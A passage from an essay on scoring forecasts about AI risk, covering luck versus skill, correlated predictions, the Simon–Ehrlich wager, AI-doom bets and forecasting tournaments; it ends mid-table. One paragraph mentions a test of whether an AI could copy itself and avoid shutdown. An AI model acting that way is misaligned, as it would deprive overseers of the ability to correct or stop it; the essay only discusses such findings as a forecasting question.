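The safe past almost rules out the belief in the top row, but hardly anybody holds it. It is only weak evidence against the other three, which are much closer to what people warning about AI say now. It counts heavily against people who placed the danger in years that have already passed. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast of self-improving AI by 2020 was also wrong, since 2020 passed without it.

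Landau-Taylor's sequence of failed fears also supports a separate, somewhat stronger conclusion. Before looking at any argument about AI, a person who has heard eight such alarms come to nothing has reason to think that the ninth probably will too. Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 90%. Someone who thinks the eight fears were much weaker than the fear of AI should go lower, and someone who can add dozens of comparable false alarms should go higher. A 10% chance of the end of civilisation would still be far too high to ignore.

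## Telling skill from luck in a short record

The years without an AI catastrophe provide little evidence about whether warners or sceptics have better judgement, so any comparison has to rely on their forecasts about smaller things. Most people in the debate have made too few of those forecasts to rule out luck.

### How many predictions it takes

Take a forecaster who gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right where a coin would get 50%. Statisticians usually want a test that a coin-tosser passes no more than 5% of the time and a real forecaster passes at least 80% of the time. The American standards agency NIST, in *Sample sizes required*, derives the usual formula for factories that check their defect rates. For this forecaster it gives

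n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 152.

The 5% and the 80% correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations (the usual measure of chance variation). On 150 questions, a coin gets 75 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the pass mark is about 85. The forecaster averages 90, with about the same standard deviation, and reaches 85 roughly 80% of the time.

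| True share of right answers | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 80% | about 18 |

With only 20 questions, the pass mark is 15, and the forecaster who is right 60% of the time reaches it about one time in eight. She would typically get 12 right, a result only 1.5 times as likely with her level of skill as with coin-tossing. The same share of right answers over 150 questions would be about 20 times as likely. Few people who argue about AI have close to 150 resolved forecasts, and the State of AI Report made only 69 forecasts in eight years.

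Scoring a forecaster's probabilities can reduce the number of questions needed to tell skill from luck. Suppose she says 50% on half of the questions and 70% on the other half, and is well calibrated. She is right about 60% of the time overall. Her Brier score differs from that of someone who always says 50%, but only on the questions where she said 70%, and about 37 of those are enough. That makes about 75 questions in all, half as many as before, because her probabilities show which answers were guesses.

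Telling two decent forecasters apart is much harder. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always ten percentage points off. When the true probability is 50%, the worse forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.01 worse per question, while luck typically shifts the gap between their scores on a single question by about 0.1. The worse forecaster still comes out ahead 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400. Meeting the 5% and 80% conditions would take about 620 questions.

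MacKay also gives a rule for real forecasts, where nobody knows the true probabilities. If two people's forecasts typically differ by 0.1, then over 100 questions their average scores should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes that one is better. He applied this to a World Cup forecasting tournament he had won. He had beaten his head of department, who copied the bookmakers' odds, by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

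### The lucky survivor

If 1,000 people guess at random on eight yes-or-no questions, about four of them will get all eight right (1,000 ÷ 2⁸ = 3.9). On the next eight questions, these four people will average about four right, like everyone else.

A perfect record is still some evidence of skill. Suppose ten of the 1,000 are experts who get 80% of such questions right. On average, about 1.7 of them will get all eight right (10 × 0.8⁸), along with about four of the 990 guessers. A person with a perfect score therefore has about a 30% chance of being an expert, up from 1% before the test. Anyone who sees only the winner and doesn't know how many people took part will greatly overestimate that chance.

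The winner of a large forecasting contest may not be among the best forecasters, even when everyone has some skill. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly between 0 and 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The most accurate contestants all made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many worse forecasters erred by chance towards the actual outcomes. When even the best contestants were typically 15 points off, the winners came from nearer the top. Aldous warned that real forecasters tend to make the same errors, which his model left out.

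We can tell whether a winner was skilled or lucky by looking at their later forecasts. In the real tournaments that Aldous discusses, the organisers put each year's top performers into elite teams, and these "superforecasters" stayed accurate over hundreds of questions for two more years. If they had only been lucky, most of them would have fallen back to the average.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, studied the quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation that the Wall Street Journal collected from economists. According to Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the analyst who correctly called six extreme events, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, foresaw high inflation when most of his colleagues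 expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Suppose two extreme events occur in forty quarters. A careful forecaster predicts an extreme event once and has a 50% chance of being right. A reckless one predicts an extreme event in twenty quarters picked at random, and on average predicts one of the two events correctly. Reckless forecasters will then average twice as many famous hits as careful ones, along with about 19 false alarms each, which the public forgets.

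Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all", which is too strong as a general rule. If careful forecasters in some field make bold calls fairly often and are usually right when they do, a correct bold call is some evidence of skill. To judge how much, a listener again needs to know how many bold calls the person has made.

Someone the public knows only because they foresaw ChatGPT, or an attack like the one on Hugging Face, is in the same position as Sohn. Their fame depended on that prediction coming true, so it is poor evidence of their skill. It is fairer to set that prediction aside and score their later ones, along with any earlier ones that nobody noticed at the time.

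The same applies to people who are famous for a mistake. Denrell says the people who doubted that Elvis or the Beatles would succeed were probably being sensible, given what they knew. Their doubts were recalled later because they turned out to be wrong. A sceptic who is often quoted for one wrong claim about what computers would never do deserves to have the rest of their record examined too.

### Ten forecasts that count as one

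All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists independence among the main qualities of a good question set, because otherwise one piece of luck can raise a forecaster's score on many questions.

Forecasts about AI often share an assumption and so succeed or fail together. For example, someone in 2020 might have assumed that AI would keep improving as companies trained larger models on more data and chips, and based ten forecasts on that assumption, about exam results, coding, translation, chip sales and so on.

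To estimate how many independent forecasts these are worth, take two typical ones and ask how likely each was beforehand. Then ask how likely the second became once the first had come true. If learning about the first raised the second from 50% to 90%, it rose by 40 points out of a possible 50, so the correlation is 0.8. In general, if the two forecasts were equally likely beforehand, with probability m, and the second rises to c once the first comes true, the correlation is

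r = (c − m) / (1 − m).

The effective number of forecasts is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten forecasts with r = 0.8 have an effective number of 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more forecasts of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or 1.25 here. With r = 0.1, the ten would count as about five.

The formula assumes that every pair of forecasts is equally correlated, and a judge's estimate of r will be rough, but a rough estimate is far better than treating r as zero. Most records contain several groups of related forecasts, so the judge can group the forecasts by their main assumption and apply the formula to each group. Suppose a record of 150 forecasts depends on fifteen separate assumptions, with ten forecasts for each and r = 0.8 within each group. The record is then equivalent to about 18 independent forecasts, which is too few to tell a forecaster who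 is right 60% of the time from one who guesses at random. The discount applies to misses as well as hits.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered a bet to people who thought resources were running out. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who had forecast mass famine in the 1970s, accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. Simon let them pick the raw materials and any date more than a year away. They picked $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. If the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him.

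All five metals in Simon and Ehrlich's bet fell in price, adjusted for inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, and people have cited the result ever since as proof that Simon was right about scarcity.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet with the same metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and concluded that "it is always better to be lucky than good". Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods and Simon the rest, with an average gain for Ehrlich of 12.8%. The 1980s were among the fifteen worst periods for Ehrlich, and the ten years to 2008 were the best. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5% of the time.

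The 99 periods amount to far fewer than 99 separate tests, however, because a period that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951. The data contain only about ten decades that don't overlap, and Kiel and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades. A fair coin would give a side named in advance at least six wins out of ten 38% of the time. So the rerun is good evidence that the starting year decided the bet, but weak evidence that Ehrlich had the better side.

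Simon's defenders have rerun the bet too. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* prices the metals in hours of blue-collar work and finds that Simon wins 54.2% of ten-year periods between 1900 and 2019. The contract was void if the United States was at war when it ended, so the article also removes the years of the world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror. Simon wins 69.9% of the 73 periods that remain. Hours of work are a sensible measure of how affordable metals are, but the two men bet on prices after inflation, and wages rose much faster than prices. The long trend supports Simon better than the bet did, since a worker had to work 87% fewer hours to buy the metals in 2019 than in 1900.

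Suppose Ehrlich had a 60% chance of winning a ten-year bet on metals if his worldview was right, and Simon had a 60% chance if his was. Simon's win in 1990 then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.60 divided by 0.40), which should have moved an undecided observer from 50% to 60% in favour of Simon's view. Anyone who moved much further must have thought that metal prices follow scarcity closely over ten years. Reruns of the bet suggest they don't, since booms, wars and cartels also move prices.

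The bet may also have measured the wrong thing. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, not whether resources as a whole are running out. On that view, even a hundred such bets would not have settled the main disagreement. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as an investment and finds that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a carefully chosen basket, so the choice of metals was another accident that affected the result.

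The two men's other bets, made and refused, are no clearer as evidence of skill. *Care to Wager Again?* recounts that in 1995 Simon refused a new bet, offered by Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider, on fifteen trends that included temperature, fish catches and AIDS deaths. Simon would have lost on eleven. He thought, with some reason, that several of the trends were poor measures of human welfare. The trends were also related to one another, so eleven losses would have been weaker evidence than eleven independent ones. In 1996 he bet a forestry professor that timber would get cheaper over five years, and he paid up early after the price rose.

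People who lose a bet can see luck's part in the result more easily than the winners can. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, describes a $100 bet on global warming that the climate scientist James Hansen won within six months, when 1990 became the warmest year then on record. Hugh Ellsaesser, who lost, said "I think he lucked out" and didn't change his mind. He may have been right about the luck, since one hot year is weak evidence of a trend, although warming in later decades supported Hansen. Simon's admirers could also have said that luck helped him win his bet on metals.

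### Records need a baseline

A forecaster can be right every time without showing any skill by predicting only what is nearly certain. A sceptic who says each January that AI won't wipe out humanity that year has never been wrong, and neither has a warner who says next year's models will be better than this year's.

Judges can correct for this by scoring simple rules on the same questions. One rule is "no change", which predicts that things will stay as they are. Another extends the recent trend. The choice between them matters a great deal in a field that moves as fast as AI. Suppose a measure of AI ability has doubled every year and now stands at 32. "No change" predicts 32 for next year, and the trend predicts 64. If the figure turns out to be 58, a forecaster who said 50 was off by 8, which is much better than "no change" (off by 26) but slightly worse than the trend (off by 6). Forecasters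 should have to beat whichever simple rule does best.

That is a high bar even for very good forecasters, who as individuals failed to beat either rule on 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

A third baseline is what other people expected, and it is often the hardest to beat. In Denrell and Fang's data, the economists whose forecasts were closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. But someone who copies the consensus gets a good score without adding new information, so accuracy alone doesn't make a forecaster worth consulting.

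MacKay describes departing from the baseline as a kind of stake. If the baseline probability is f and a forecaster says f + e, her gain in Brier score over the baseline is

2e(X − f) − e²,

where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the baseline for some kind of AI accident is 10% and a warner says 30%. She gains 0.32 if the accident happens and loses 0.08 if it doesn't, so she breaks even if such accidents happen 20% of the time. If they happen a quarter of the time, she beats the baseline even though three out of four of her warnings come to nothing. A sceptic who says 10% every time gains and loses nothing. If he says 2%, he is staking something as well, and he comes out ahead if the accidents happen less than 6% of the time.

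Baselines don't make every pair of records comparable. In a place where it rains on half of all days, always forecasting a 50% chance of rain gives a Brier score of 0.25, and where it rains on one day in ten, always forecasting 10% gives 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.15 in the wet place has beaten her baseline, while one who scores 0.10 in the dry place has done worse than his, despite the lower score. Dividing each score by its baseline helps, but MacKay thinks there is no fair way to compare scores on different sets of events. Warners and sceptics have mostly chosen their own questions, so the cleanest comparison would come from asking both the same questions before anyone knows the answers.

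## Bets and registered predictions

A registered prediction is a forecast put on public record before the event, with a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. A bet is a registered prediction with an opponent who backs a different forecast on the same question. People who judge old forecasts have to argue about who said what, by when, and what the words meant. Two people who bet properly agree on all of that beforehand, and neither can say later that the other had an easier question.

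If people publish all their bets, readers can also count how many they made. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has won 23 bets out of 23, keeps a numbered inventory with each bet's exact wording, date and status (Caplan 2016), so anyone can check for losses without relying on his memory. In March 2010, for example, he bet a blogger $100 that US unemployment would fall below 8% in some month before June 2015.

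Someone with better judgment can lose a bet through bad luck, which may be what happened in the Simon–Ehrlich wager. The question the bettors chose may also have little to do with what they disagree about, and the odds may not reflect how confident either of them was.

### The Olympiad forecast

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about how AI would improve. Christiano expected fairly smooth, predictable progress, while Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict. They looked for a question they would answer differently and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six problems.

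In early 2022, Paul Christiano wrote down his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and work within its time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano promised that Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold.

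A bit is a factor of two in the likelihood ratio. If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 16% to 8%, or 2 in Yudkowsky's favour (one bit), and an observer who began at 50% would move to 67% for his view. If no AI won, the ratio would be 92% to 84%, or 1.1 in Christiano's favour (about an eighth of a bit), and the same observer would move to 52% for Christiano's view. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to state a higher figure in advance if he meant to claim more than one bit if an AI won. He didn't, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

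In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed that the answer to the question was yes.

Yudkowsky won, and the update in his favor is a factor of 2, which may be too large. When Christiano first suggested that observers double the relative weight they gave Yudkowsky, a reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

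The winner's forecast was also poor in absolute terms. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored a better 0.25. One reader said in 2022 that most people who worked in deep learning would probably give a probability above 16%. If that was true, most of them would have beaten both bettors. A bet shows which of two people forecast better, but not how either compares with everyone else.

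Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI models' results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about AI's mathematical ability, because the problems were oddly lopsided in difficulty. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems from 5 (easiest) to 50 (hardest). He rated the five problems that the models solved 25 or less, and the one they failed 50, a rating he had given only two other problems since 2000. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 in an American contest that spring, and one rated 40 in the 2024 Olympiad. Epoch AI did find the models' reliability impressive, since each model had one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

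This is consistent with a factor of 2, because the bet measured surprise from 2022, while Epoch AI measured it from July 2025. Much of the news arrived in between. Around the time Google's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in 2024, traders on a prediction market gave a gold by 2025 about a 69% chance. Someone who already held that view would have been only slightly surprised by the gold a year later.

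Luck in the choice of problems still mattered. A former silver medallist had warned Christiano in 2022 that in some years a program could win gold without being able to solve the really hard problems. He thought a set of special-purpose solvers might have solved five of the six 2015 problems. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem under contest conditions at less than 4%, and in 2025 both models failed to solve it. He had said in advance that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind less than one with it.

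He had also said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Those shifts correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, which match the credit he offered. Few people who make predictions say beforehand what they would conclude from the result, and it would prevent a good deal of argument if more did.

Both beliefs are about the pace of AI progress. Christiano and Yudkowsky both warn about AI risk, so Yudkowsky's win doesn't favour warners over sceptics. It should slightly shift the views of people who are calm because they expect AI to improve slowly, but it isn't evidence about whether a very capable AI would turn against people.

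### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction in the ordinary way can't collect if they win. Econlib (2012) described the usual solution, in which the optimist pays first. If the world ends, the pessimist has had the use of the money, and if it doesn't, the pessimist repays more than they received. As a reader of *Betting on bad futures* put it, people who expect the end should take out loans and people who don't should issue them. The post's writer offered bets to colleagues who feared, because of a film, that the world would end that year, and they all declined.

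Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The terms in Caplan (2017) are unusually careful. The world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately ends the world with an AI that does exactly as told.

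Nobody else took up the offer until April 2026, when Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, accepted similar terms. In Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the payment is $250 now against $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Caplan doubles his money in about 3.7 years instead of 13, so his return above inflation is

2^(1/3.7) − 1 ≈ 20% a year,

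against 5.5% a year on the bet with Yudkowsky.

These numbers don't show that Colbourn thinks the chance of doom is at least 50%, even though he receives $250, risks $500, and so breaks even at that chance. An ordinary loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. If he could borrow $250 elsewhere at 10% above inflation and the world survived, he would owe about $356 in January 2030, which is less than the $500 he risks in the bet.

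| Chance that AI ends the world by 2030 | Expected repayment on the bet | Expected repayment on the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $495 | $352 |
| 50% | $250 | $178 |
| 90% | $50 | $36 |

The loan costs less than the bet in every row, so a borrower who cares only about money should choose the loan whatever he believes. Whether he takes the bet depends on what other credit he can get and what else he wants from betting.

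In 2024 Colbourn made a similar bet with a donor, who gave €10,000 to PauseAI. Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He explained that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, though he could borrow against cryptocurrency at roughly 10%. He mainly wanted to show that he meant what he said, and he thought money for PauseAI was worth far more in 2024 than in 2028.

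Caplan's side of the bet is equally weak evidence of how likely he thinks doom is. If the world survives, his $250 would grow to $269 in a safe investment at 2% above inflation, while the bet gives him $500 if Colbourn pays. If the world is destroyed, neither is any use to him. He should therefore prefer the bet however likely he thinks doom is, as long as he puts the chance that Colbourn fails to pay below about 46%. Caplan more or less admitted this in 2017, when he called the first bet primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and another reader thought the main uncertainty was whether both men would remember to settle up.

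Yudkowsky wrote that his bet with Caplan "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He had lost two large bets in 2016, one against a computer beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump becoming president, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky therefore thought, half-jokingly, that it would be good to have Caplan's luck on the side of human survival.

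Caplan also argues that people who took doom seriously would be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and he has never met one who claimed to. This argument has some force against a person who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but very little against Hubinger, who puts the chance of doom within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance of never having to repay a ten-year loan is worth about the same as one percentage point off the interest rate, and few people would mortgage their house for that.

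A better bet would pay out only in worlds where the loser can pay and a bank loan is no substitute. One of Caplan's readers reported that he gave Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, he is to get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI without aligning it and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet makes financial sense for Yudkowsky only if he thinks there is at most a 1% chance of both things happening. This commits him to a view about the danger itself, although $10 gives little reason to think hard about it.

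Another proposal is for warners to bet that protective measures, such as a ban on new data centres, will pass, because they expect to live longer and have more use for their winnings if one does. This would give them a reason to bet, but it would also make it harder to infer their beliefs from the odds they accept. A warner who bet on a ban at 30% might think its chance was only 20%.

### Searching for a question that would move both sides

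In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to work out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were AI specialists worried about the risk, recruited through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

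Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and by video, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4, not because of anything they heard in the discussions.

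The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would most shift their estimates. The majority would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. The worried group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing.

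On average, the answer should narrow the gap between the typical pair from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much a good question can change one person's estimate. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance of a yes, which would raise her estimate to 3.4%, while a no would lower it to 0.4%. For her, the likelihood ratio of a yes is about 3.4, higher than that of the Olympiad result on its own subject.

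A single question can't do more because the two groups start so far apart. A risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 830. Moving the typical sceptic to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, or nearly eight bits. That is about as much evidence as eight independent results as strong as the Olympiad gold, all pointing towards catastrophe.

The project also found that some popular subjects for bets, such as the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities, were not strong cruxes for either group. The worried group cared most about alignment research, and the sceptics about new lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power, so a result that changed one group's views would often not change the other's. One question that would shift both groups' views was whether people they respected had changed their minds by 2030.

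Part of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups thought AI would very likely be better than people at nearly all paid mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%). They also nearly agreed on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. A bet that ends in 2030 can test their disagreement about timing only through early signs.

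With only 22 participants, the medians could easily have been different if other people had been recruited. But the participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so they probably hadn't simply misunderstood each other. In a later project, researchers developed better questions by interviewing experts about what would change their minds. The resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the AI questions that drew the most interest on two forecasting sites.

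### Bets still running

When a bet doesn't involve a loan, its odds put a lower limit on how likely the bettor thinks they are to win. Someone who stakes s to win w breaks even on average if the chance of winning is s/(s + w).

| Who | Wins if | Stakes | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage, against Gary Marcus | AI can do 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 to win $2,000 | 91% |
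| Holden Karnofsky, against Bryan Caplan | World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | $1,000 to win $5,000 | 17% |
| A writer who expected an AI crash | Two of three revenue figures collapse by the end of 2026 | $5,000 to win $25,000 | 17% |

Marcus and Brundage made the first bet on 30 December 2024. Brundage, who expects fast progress, had recently left OpenAI, where he advised on readiness for AGI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They are right, because Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even. Brundage needs 91%, but this is weaker evidence of his confidence than it appears, because each man has promised to give his stake to charity whoever wins, and the result decides only who picks the charity.

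Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in early January 2025. The scoring rule explains much of that, because Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks. Four are things ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a film, and two need a professional, such as writing a legal brief without invented cases. The other four are writing books good enough for a Pulitzer, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, making discoveries good enough for a Nobel, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage needs at least two of these four, so even if AI can translate the proofs, it must also produce work good enough for one of the three prizes.

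Marcus could therefore win even if AI does seven of the ten tasks, which would be much closer to the world Brundage described. The judges should publish the number of tasks done, because it will be more informative than the name of the winner. Marcus has also registered a forecast of that number. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he said that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

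The same collection includes optimists whose registered forecasts were wrong. The programmer Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025.

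Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy enormously but isn't sure in which direction. Caplan describes their bet on this in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. One way for Karnofsky to win is for world output to quadruple by 2044, which would take growth of about 7% a year for twenty years. He believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period. If he wins because output quadrupled, he will have been right about AI's importance, but the result won't show whether AI is dangerous.

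The third bet is nearly over. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the pessimist wins if two of three things happen: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. All three companies now earn many times those amounts, so he has almost certainly lost. He first put his chance of winning at a quarter, which made the bet worth $2,500 to him on average. He later cut it to about one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the bet. One advantage of betting over posting forecasts is that the original bet stands even if the bettor changes his mind.

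Freddie deBoer, who thinks tomorrow will be more or less like today, proposed a bet in early 2026 that the American economy would still be normal on 14 February 2029. He wins only if all his conditions hold, but they are very loose. Unemployment may reach 18%, the stock market may more than triple, and the economy may grow by 35% in three years, which is over 10% a year. A win would therefore rule out only the wildest forecasts, while a loss caused by AI would seriously undermine his general view.

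### Writing a good one

1. Start with the belief you want to test. Each side should write down its estimate of the larger claim, then what that estimate would become after a yes and after a no. If neither answer would move either person, they should look for another question.

2. State both probabilities exactly. "Above 16%" left Christiano to decide what Yudkowsky meant. Then choose a price between the two. At 12%, Yudkowsky would have staked $12 against Christiano's $88, and each would have expected to gain $4 by his own figures. As *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* complains, the public site Long Bets allows only even odds, at which these two could not have bet at all, because both thought gold unlikely.

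3. Name the source of the figures and work out what they amount to. Caplan's unemployment bet specified the official rate as first reported, because governments revise their statistics. Somebody once offered to bet that AI would kill more than 0.001 people per 100,000 by 2050, which sounds like a measure of disaster but comes to about 80 people worldwide.

4. Ask a hostile reader to find a cheap way to win. The Olympiad readers found several in a few days. Marcus and Brundage limited the cost to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so that nobody can win by building an enormous machine for one purpose.

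5. Say what happens if something goes wrong. Suppose someone bets that superintelligence will come early and lets a question on a forecasting site decide. If the site closes or rewords the question, the bet may go to the other side by default. Splitting the stakes or naming a second source is fairer.

6. Choose a judge who has no stake, and a substitute. Karnofsky let Caplan judge their bet, with three named replacements, which shows admirable trust but is a poor model for strangers. People who grade their own forecasts need tests that don't depend on taste. *Hurtling through 2026* checks, among other things, whether an AI can write a text adventure that its author considers as good as a particular favourite, and no outsider can verify that.

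7. Keep the first version and date every change. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task about proofs to twenty papers that rely on results already in computer-checked libraries. They published the change beside the original wording, so readers can see that it made Brundage's task easier.

8. Publish every bet and every serious offer, including the ones that nobody accepted. An offer at generous odds that no opponent will touch is evidence about the opponents.

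9. Look for large disagreements. By Yudkowsky's own figures, the Olympiad question was worth only 0.05 bits to him on average (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). At that rate, he and Christiano would need almost ninety such questions, all independent, to reach odds of 20 to 1. If one person says 80% and the other 20%, five questions are usually enough. Each answer then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If one of the two has the probabilities right, there is a 74% chance that at least four of the five answers will favour that person, which gives odds of 64 to 1 or better.

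## Whether accuracy on near questions carries over to catastrophe

A person who keeps winning bets about AI benchmarks probably understands the next few years of AI better than their opponents do. Many people also trust the winner's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100. Nobody can directly test whether that trust is justified, because the outcome is decades away. But researchers can check whether people who forecast the near future well tend to agree about the distant one. The best evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute designed partly for this purpose.

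### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the Institute, reports that its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some accounts swap the two numbers. The superforecasters had earned the label in earlier research or finished near the top of later tournaments, mostly on questions about the next year or two. The organisers recruited the experts through advertisements, organisations that study existential risk, university departments and research laboratories.

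The tournament had 172 questions and four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and forecast again. In the last stage, participants could revise their forecasts once more. The organisers paid for accuracy where they could. For distant questions they paid people for predicting what the other participants would say, and also rewarded persuasive written arguments.

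After months of argument that changed hardly anyone's forecast, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The Irish Times attributed the 0.38% to superforecasters and experts together, but it was the superforecasters' figure alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the medians for extinction from any cause at 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

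These experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% estimate therefore comes from specialists who were willing to spend months thinking about human extinction, and a random sample of AI researchers might have given a different figure.

### The first results

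By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, about the distance between the 50th and the 57th percentile. That gap could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individuals were less accurate than forecasts that assumed no change or extrapolated trends. The Institute thinks this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

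Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
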